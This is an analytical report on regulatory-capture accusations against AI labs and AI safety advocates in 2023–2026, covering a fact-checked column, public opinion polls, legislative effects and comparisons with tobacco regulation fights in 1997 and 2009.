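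Some of this is right. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and gave heavily to AI safety groups, and Erickson's figure for Meta's profit in 2025 is accurate. Other claims don't hold up:

- Erickson wrote that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round. According to the company's own announcement in 2021, Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part.
- He wrote that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement to regulate it. Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in the company, and they are not known for funding that movement.
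- He cited a sample in which 76% of the accounts that reposted Coxon's message were foreign. Most people who use X live outside the United States, so this is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign.
- He described Meta as the competitor most exposed, with open models about four months behind the best closed ones. By then the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese developers such as Moonshot.
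- He warned that an approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic because start-ups would not reach the threshold. A start-up below the threshold would not need approval.

Erickson's remark that Claude concluded the affair looked like "a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture" adds little, because he had asked it to pull the threads together and a chatbot given that task will usually find a pattern. Coxon may well have taken a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, as the column says, but that would not show that anyone arranged his resignation four years later.

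The heads of AI companies had also begun to use part of the accusation against each other. In April 2026 Altman described Anthropic's message as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Amodei had just repeated his warning about an employment crisis, soon after Anthropic announced a model it would give only to selected partners. Three years earlier, Altman had been the main person accused of using fear to sell AI. He ran Anthropic's largest competitor, so his remark deserves the same suspicion as the warnings he was criticising.

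LeCun, who had left Meta, extended the charge to predictions of mass unemployment. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said, arguing that they have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and he recommended listening to economists instead (Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observed that if AI seems dangerous, investors may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely.

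These three complaints are versions of the motive claim. None involves a rule, and all three could be true of a company that never asked Congress for anything. A frightening advertisement might still help a company that later sought a licence, but claims about the advertisement and the lobbying need separate evidence.

### What the public thought

Few polls of American adults included questions about why AI companies issue warnings or propose rules. Two that did are Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and a 2026 Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Others covered related subjects, such as trust, power and the reasons companies promote AI. They include Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by CBS News (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*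 (2026), and a YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | What AI companies' proposed regulations are "primarily designed" to do | 43% benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition; 9% protect the public; 15% both equally; 33% not sure |
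| Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Whether AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it | About half said yes; 26% called it marketing to make products seem more powerful or important |
| CBS News | 2,064 adults, 13–15 May 2026 | Why companies promote the use of AI | Large majorities said to gain power and to replace workers |
| YouGov, for the Little Tech Association | 1,275 adults, 6–13 July 2026 | Whether large technology companies have too much power | 71% said too much; 2% too little |
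| Quinnipiac | Adults, released 30 September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Who should make decisions about advanced AI | AI companies came fourth |

Verasight's poll came closest to testing the accusation itself, and 43% of respondents chose it, a large share for such a specific charge. Excluding those who weren't sure, the share was nearly two-thirds. Suspicion was highest among people under 30, 53% of whom chose it, compared with 39% of those aged 50 or over.

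But the wording probably inflated the figure. The answer combined two claims, that the proposals serve the companies and that they do so by blocking competition. Respondents who thought the companies wanted weak rules for themselves, as critics of Anthropic's leaked bill did in October, had no matching option and may have chosen this one as the closest. Verasight also didn't name a company or describe a proposal. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, and when Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Many respondents may have been expressing a general distrust of big companies.

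The same people strongly supported the kinds of rules that Anthropic had proposed earlier that month: 89% wanted companies to disclose safety tests, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost equal support for the blocking power among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%). These questions apparently offered no "not sure" option, so they overstate how settled people's views were. Still, if 43% thought the companies' proposals were meant to block competition and only 19% opposed the blocking power, at least 24% of the sample supported the power despite that suspicion.

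The Politico poll, by the London firm Public First, was more favourable to the labs' leaders. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described those who doubted the industry's sincerity as "a loud minority." The timing may have helped the industry, since interviews began the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing and within a week of Coxon's resignation. The poll's alternative to sincerity was marketing, so it did not measure how many people thought the warnings were meant to produce regulation that would help the labs.

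More people saw the companies' proposals as self-serving (43%) than saw their warnings as marketing (26%). The two answers are compatible, because an executive can fear AI and still ask for rules that help the company. LeCun said roughly this about some of his rivals in 2023. If the polls are close to right, a fair number of Americans hold a more careful version of the accusation than Andreessen's.

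Neither poll shows whether suspicion had grown, which would require the same question at an earlier date. The 2025 poll, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, found support for heavy regulation but did not ask about motives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. That distrust is not a good measure of suspicion about motives, because a person could distrust the leaders for exaggerating the danger, for playing it down, or for something unrelated such as privacy.

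The YouGov poll should be read with particular care because the Little Tech Association sponsored it. The association represents about 200 smaller technology companies, and Y Combinator, which had organised start-ups against SB 1047, is one of its founding members and largest funders. A week before releasing the poll, the association urged the government not to ban Chinese open models. The finding that people think Big Tech is too powerful is believable, but it doesn't show that they agree with the association about safety rules.

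### What the charge changed

Officials rarely cited the accusation as a reason for their decisions, which suggests that it did not change policy directly. Newsom did not mention capture when he vetoed SB 1047. In the January 2025 order replacing Biden's AI policy, Trump described the old rules as barriers to innovation and demanded AI systems free of ideological bias, but he did not say that the labs had wanted those rules. The Senate vote on the moratorium also suggests that the accusation had little influence, since 99 senators voted to keep states free to pass the laws that the accusers disliked.

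Two later documents from the Trump administration come closer to the accusation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models partly because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider. The December 2025 order against state AI laws said that a patchwork of 50 regimes made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Both express a concern about competition that Sacks shared, and he helped to shape the administration's AI policy. But the December order objects to the number of state laws, and neither document depends on the theory that frontier labs had schemed to get those laws passed, because a government that wanted faster growth and victory over China would have had enough reason to adopt both.

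Officials rarely put an accusation against a company into an order or a statute, so the absence of the regulatory-capture accusation from those documents doesn't prove that it had no effect. Vance, Sacks and Krishnan all repeated versions of it while in office. The accusation may have made other officials less willing to listen to a lab's safety proposals, which would leave little trace in the public record.

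The design of bills provides better evidence. At Altman's hearing, Josh Hawley warned that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Four months later, he and Richard Blumenthal published a licensing framework with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff, citing capture and the revolving door between industry and government. Worry about capture therefore changed the proposal, but Hawley still supported licensing. SB 1047 had a similar rule for its board, and the FRONTIER Act has one for evaluators.

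Exemptions for small companies are harder to attribute to the accusation. The clearest case is SB 53. Amodei's remark to KQED about not wanting to be accused of stifling competition is nearly an admission that the accusation influenced the exemption Anthropic proposed. But this is his own account, and he also said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition. Legislators had other reasons to accept the exemption, since small businesses are popular and a small state office can supervise only a limited number of companies.

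The accusation cannot be credited with every provision that its supporters like, because exemptions were part of the discussion from the beginning. Three weeks before Andreessen accused AI executives of wanting a cartel, Altman told senators that he wanted to exempt small firms. The EU's AI Act relieves many open-source models of some documentation duties, but its drafters explained this by open software's contribution to research and growth.

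Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 suggest that legislators were usually moved by claims about who would benefit from a bill, rather than by attacks on its sponsors' motives. He narrowed the shutdown duty and the rules on adapted models after developers and start-ups objected to them. He could accept that a clause would hurt small companies without accepting that anyone had written it for that purpose. Claims about a clause's effects also gave him something specific to amend, which attacks on motives did not.

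## Whether lower-profile advocacy would have escaped it

AI safety advocates could have worked through advice, staffing and private meetings instead of public warnings and campaigns, and several people recommended something like this before 2023. Whether or not it would have produced better laws, this approach would probably have made the motive claim in regulatory-capture accusations less common, because there would have been fewer public warnings whose motives people could question. The claims about benefit, lobbying and outcome depend much less on publicity.

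### The case for silence before 2023

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, its head, Karnofsky, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that publicizing the danger could lead to inaccurate media coverage, and so to premature or counterproductive regulation. He believed some such coverage had already appeared. He wanted to support technical researchers, as well as institutions with the expertise to work out what governments and companies should do.

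*Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that most people working on AI safety held an even more cautious view. They thought only research was useful at that stage and that "even outreach to elites should wait". They reasoned that there was little to ask of governments because nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, and that regulation might restrict ethical developers and leave development to less ethical ones. They also thought the problem lay so far in the future that working on it was like working on climate change in 1900. The post expressed doubt that careful public outreach would do harm.

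A forum commenter on *AGI and Mainstream Culture* suggested that an arms race would start sooner if the public stopped laughing at the idea of very powerful AI and began to think that whoever built it first could take over the world, but wasn't sure the argument was right.

Grace (2022) described a "quasi-taboo" among AI safety people about slowing AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She collected the reasons she had heard for the taboo and disputed many of them. One, from a post by Scott Alexander, was that campaigning for slower progress would mean "defecting" against AI developers, and that their close friendship with the safety community helped ensure that labs took safety seriously.

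Neither Grace's lists nor the 2017 post included the fear that people would mistake safety warnings for corporate lobbying. The 2017 post came closest with its concern about ethical developers, but the concern was that rules would hurt the most careful companies, whereas the later accusers said rules would help them.

But critics had already linked worry about AI risk to the technology industry. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), published on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, answered the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had traced the worry to Silicon Valley. Alexander replied that it came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later. He made a similar argument in 2026. The 2018 dispute was about where the idea came from, not who would gain from a law.

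Accusers could have used the argument about friendship to do serious damage. Advocates who kept quiet to stay on good terms with lab employees would have invited suspicion that they were going easy on the labs.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Some advocates later decided they had been too quiet. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

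In its communications strategy the next month, MIRI rejected advice to be "more diplomatic and less bold". It thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only a blunt message would lead to measures as drastic as it wanted. It accepted that some people might stop listening to it or inviting it to meetings. It also asked insiders who had long known about the danger, but had discussed it only with each other, to start talking to their friends and families. MIRI did not mention regulatory capture in the strategy, so its change of mind is not evidence about whether quiet work would have avoided the charge.

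MIRI wrote that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but "say the watered-down version" in public. This is one group's account of what others believe, and MIRI had an interest in presenting itself as the candid one. If this account is accurate, quiet advocates were taking a risk that MIRI was not, because a leaked email could make a moderate proposal look like a disguise for a drastic one.

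MIRI is also a useful case because it campaigns loudly for a policy that it would be strange for a lab to support. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. The leading companies might still benefit by selling their existing models with no newcomer able to overtake them. But they would lose the growth their investors had paid for, and Amodei opposes a complete stop.

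### What public warnings gave the accusers

Public warnings did make it easier to accuse advocates of regulatory capture. In 2023, LeCun complained that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were supplying ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. They could hardly have done that by advising officials in private. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement also listed lab executives alongside independent scientists, and the public might never have seen those names together otherwise.

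The warnings drew a different complaint from people who wanted more regulation. In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of all-powerful AI helped technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", and that it let executives and technologists dominate the debate. Quieter advocates would have given both Nature and Andreessen less to object to.

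Advocates could have withheld their own warnings, but not those of AI executives. Altman had written about the danger in 2015, and he and Amodei had their own audiences. If the independent scientists had said nothing, the executives' warnings might have looked even more like advertising, because only people with a product to sell would have been making them.

Changing the subject of the warnings might not have helped much either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends talking about specific harms instead of extinction, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their lives. This may be a good way to reach the public, but concrete warnings from Anthropic still drew accusations. When it described a specific cyberattack in 2025, LeCun accused it of trying to get open models banned, and when Amodei warned about unemployment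 in 2026, Altman called the company's message marketing. The fact that the warnings came from a lab seems to have mattered more to the accusers than the subject.

The 2026 polls also suggest that staying silent about extinction would have done little to counter the more common suspicion, which was that the companies' proposed rules were self-serving. More Americans believed this than believed the companies' warnings were marketing, although the questions were too different for an exact comparison.

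### What the accusation needs

To accuse safety advocates of helping a lab capture its regulator, a critic needs a lab that would gain, a rule that would burden its rivals, and a financial or staffing link between the lab and the advocates. All three can exist even if the advocates never issue a public warning.

Altman didn't need the advocates' help to propose a licence. Marcus and several senators raised the danger of capture at the same hearing, before the extinction statement was published. The hearing is an imperfect test of whether quieter advocacy would have avoided the accusation, because the Future of Life Institute had published its letter calling for a pause two months earlier. But the senators were responding to a request from the head of a company, and they would probably have had the same worry without the letter.

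Quiet work funded by Open Philanthropy, including the Horizon fellowships, also drew the accusation. Karnofsky, who had warned about publicity, became one of the links between the funder and the labs. Reporters may have looked into the fellows only because the public warnings had made AI risk a political subject, but Politico had already investigated Schmidt's indirect funding of White House science staff in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. An outside donor who pays government staff is likely to attract journalists' attention whatever the donor says in public.

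Quiet work also leads critics to complain that the advocates were hiding something, which public campaigning does not. Lazzaro, for example, described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert. Anthropic's privately circulated draft bill leaked, so critics had read it before the company explained it.

### Secret talks with the tobacco companies

American anti-smoking campaigners had a bitter argument of this kind in 1997, after one of them, Matthew Myers, negotiated privately with the industry. Myers had been the main health charities' chief lobbyist on tobacco for more than 15 years. Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a strong defender of Myers, wrote in *Smoke in Their Eyes* that nobody in Washington had worked longer or harder than Myers to thwart the tobacco lobby.

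The idea of a bargain had been public since at least April 1996, when the historian Richard Kluger proposed one in the New York Times Magazine. Congress would protect the tobacco companies from lawsuits over the harm done by smoking, and in return the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate cigarettes. On 3 April 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met trial lawyers and state attorneys general in a Virginia hotel to discuss a settlement. Myers joined them, which Shatenstein calls a "secret, unilateral decision" in *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of Pertschuk's book.

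Myers's allies were furious when they found out. During the talks, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in *Tobacco Settlement* that Myers had been planning strategy with other health groups while secretly meeting the other side. He asked whether someone had brought Myers in to lend the talks "pseudo-credibility". Myers denied that he was representing the public health movement, but Nader thought this made little difference because the companies would treat him as its representative anyway.

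The negotiators announced a settlement in June. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), protesters outside Myers's office handed out leaflets with his picture and the words "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH". They also suggested that his group expected to earn millions from administering the settlement money. This was false, but people kept repeating it after the group promised to refuse the money. The health groups split into rival coalitions. The companies withdrew their support as Congress made the bill more expensive for them and gave them less protection from lawsuits, and the bill failed.

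Secrecy clearly damaged Myers's standing, but it is hard to say how much. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who led the opposition, thought the settlement was an industry ploy and would presumably have fought it even if Myers had negotiated in the open. Others might have been easier to persuade. Even Pertschuk acknowledged that Myers had failed to keep important advocates informed, and one activist told him that "when the center was silent, Stan filled the void".

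Until Myers met privately with the tobacco companies, his organisation had been very public, running newspaper advertisements that accused them of lying. The charge that he was serving the industry came after those meetings.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States and strongly supported the bill, as did leading health groups. The other large manufacturers feared it would strengthen Philip Morris's hold on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. An RJ Reynolds spokesman called it the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

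Their fear was reasonable. Products on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without approval, but a company generally needed the FDA's permission to introduce a new one unless it was substantially equivalent to an old one. The law also limited advertising, which Marlboro needed less than the smaller brands trying to win its customers. Joel Nitzkin, a public health physician quoted by Anne Landman, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" because it protected existing cigarettes and made it harder to sell less harmful products.

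The evidence of lobbying is also better in the tobacco case than in most of the AI disputes. Barker (2009) reported in *Thank You for Regulating* that Philip Morris had met congressional staff and helped write legislation. The company had criticised two early bills in public while privately gathering support for them, so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating terms to Congress. This secrecy later became some of Barker's best evidence that the company was trying to capture the FDA.

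Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, traced the 2009 tobacco law to the failed 1997 settlement. They argued that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led. If they were right, the company's gain was not evidence of whether the law was good or bad. The law also required large graphic health warnings and allowed the FDA to reduce nicotine, though not to zero. Glantz had opposed this kind of compromise for more than a decade, so he was not a neutral judge, but the paper listed the law's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

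The comparison with AI has limits. By 1997 the harm from smoking was well established, so critics of the health groups had no need to ask whether the groups had invented it, while the danger of AI catastrophe is still in dispute. The cigarette market was also old and fairly stable, so a law that discouraged new products was bound to favour the leader, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

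Myers's allies felt betrayed because their movement regarded the industry as an enemy. Many AI safety advocates, by contrast, had been friends or colleagues of lab employees for years, so a private meeting between them would betray nobody, but critics could find more personal and financial ties. Myers's opponents also wanted stricter terms for the industry, whereas most of those who accused AI safety advocates wanted lighter rules. The closest AI parallel to the quarrel over Myers is the safety advocates' criticism of Anthropic's draft bill.

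### Publicity and independence

The accusation took different forms depending on an advocate's ties to the labs, and a quiet advocate could have closer ties than a loud one.

| Advocate | Public profile | Ties to AI companies | What the accusers alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | High | Neither worked for a lab when they signed the extinction statement | They were helping the labs without meaning to |
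| Encode | High | Denied having any | It might be working for Musk or Zuckerberg |
| Hendrycks | High | Owned shares in a company that sold AI safety tests; advised xAI | He would profit from the testing that SB 1047 required |
| METR | Moderate | Some staff had strong social ties to lab employees | It was too close to Anthropic to judge it |
| RAND | Low on this work | Its chief executive was an Anthropic trustee | It was helping AI companies to write their own rules |
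| Horizon fellows | Low | A major donor had invested in Anthropic | The industry was placing its own people in Congress |

Hinton and Bengio were the most prominent people in the table, but accusers had the least to say about their personal interests. Hinton could also point to his departure from Google. Against Hendrycks and RAND, accusers could cite a shareholding or a trusteeship.

Independence did not prevent suspicion. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode even though it had no known lab funding. Andreessen's complaint about paid safety researchers was broad enough to cover almost anyone who earned a salary. But when advocates had no financial tie, accusers had to guess at their motives or point to the effects of what they said.

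The table includes only people and groups that someone accused, so it can't show how many quiet advocates escaped notice. The most useful comparison would be with quiet advocates who had no ties to any lab, but there is little public record of them if they succeeded in avoiding attention. It is also impossible to observe how 2023 would have gone if Hinton and Bengio had stayed silent while Altman still called for licensing. Being independent of the labs probably protects advocates better than staying quiet, but these cases can't prove it.

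### What advocates could do about it

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and people on every side have neglected it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticised an article about AI policy whose 17 authors included five with undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, among them a vice-president at Meta and a co-founder of the start-up World Labs. It described such omissions as a warning sign when authors call for more evidence before strict regulation. Disclosure makes a charge of concealment much harder to sustain, although it does not remove a conflict of interest and can give critics material, as it did when SE Gyges cited METR's own statement about its staff's social ties.

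Independent funding addresses the conflict of interest itself, but it may not end the accusation. The false story about Myers's group persisted after the group promised to refuse money. Independent funding is also becoming harder to arrange, because much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from Anthropic's shareholders. A group that takes such money could at least seek other donors as well, so that it would survive if a funder with lab shares withdrew.

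Open opposition to the labs is evidence of independence that outsiders can check. For example, Encode's general counsel criticised Anthropic's draft bill, and METR criticised the company's risk report. Opposing only one lab is less convincing because people may suspect that a rival is behind the criticism, as OpenAI did with Encode.

Exempting small developers weakens the claim that regulation benefits large AI companies more than lower-profile advocacy would, because it changes who bears the compliance costs. The 2009 tobacco law exempted products already on sale, which helped the market leader. California's SB 53 exempts small companies instead, so anyone could check Sacks's charge about start-ups against its text. Advocates who support strict duties for open-weight releases would still have to defend the advantage those duties give closed labs, because a revenue exemption does not remove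 it.
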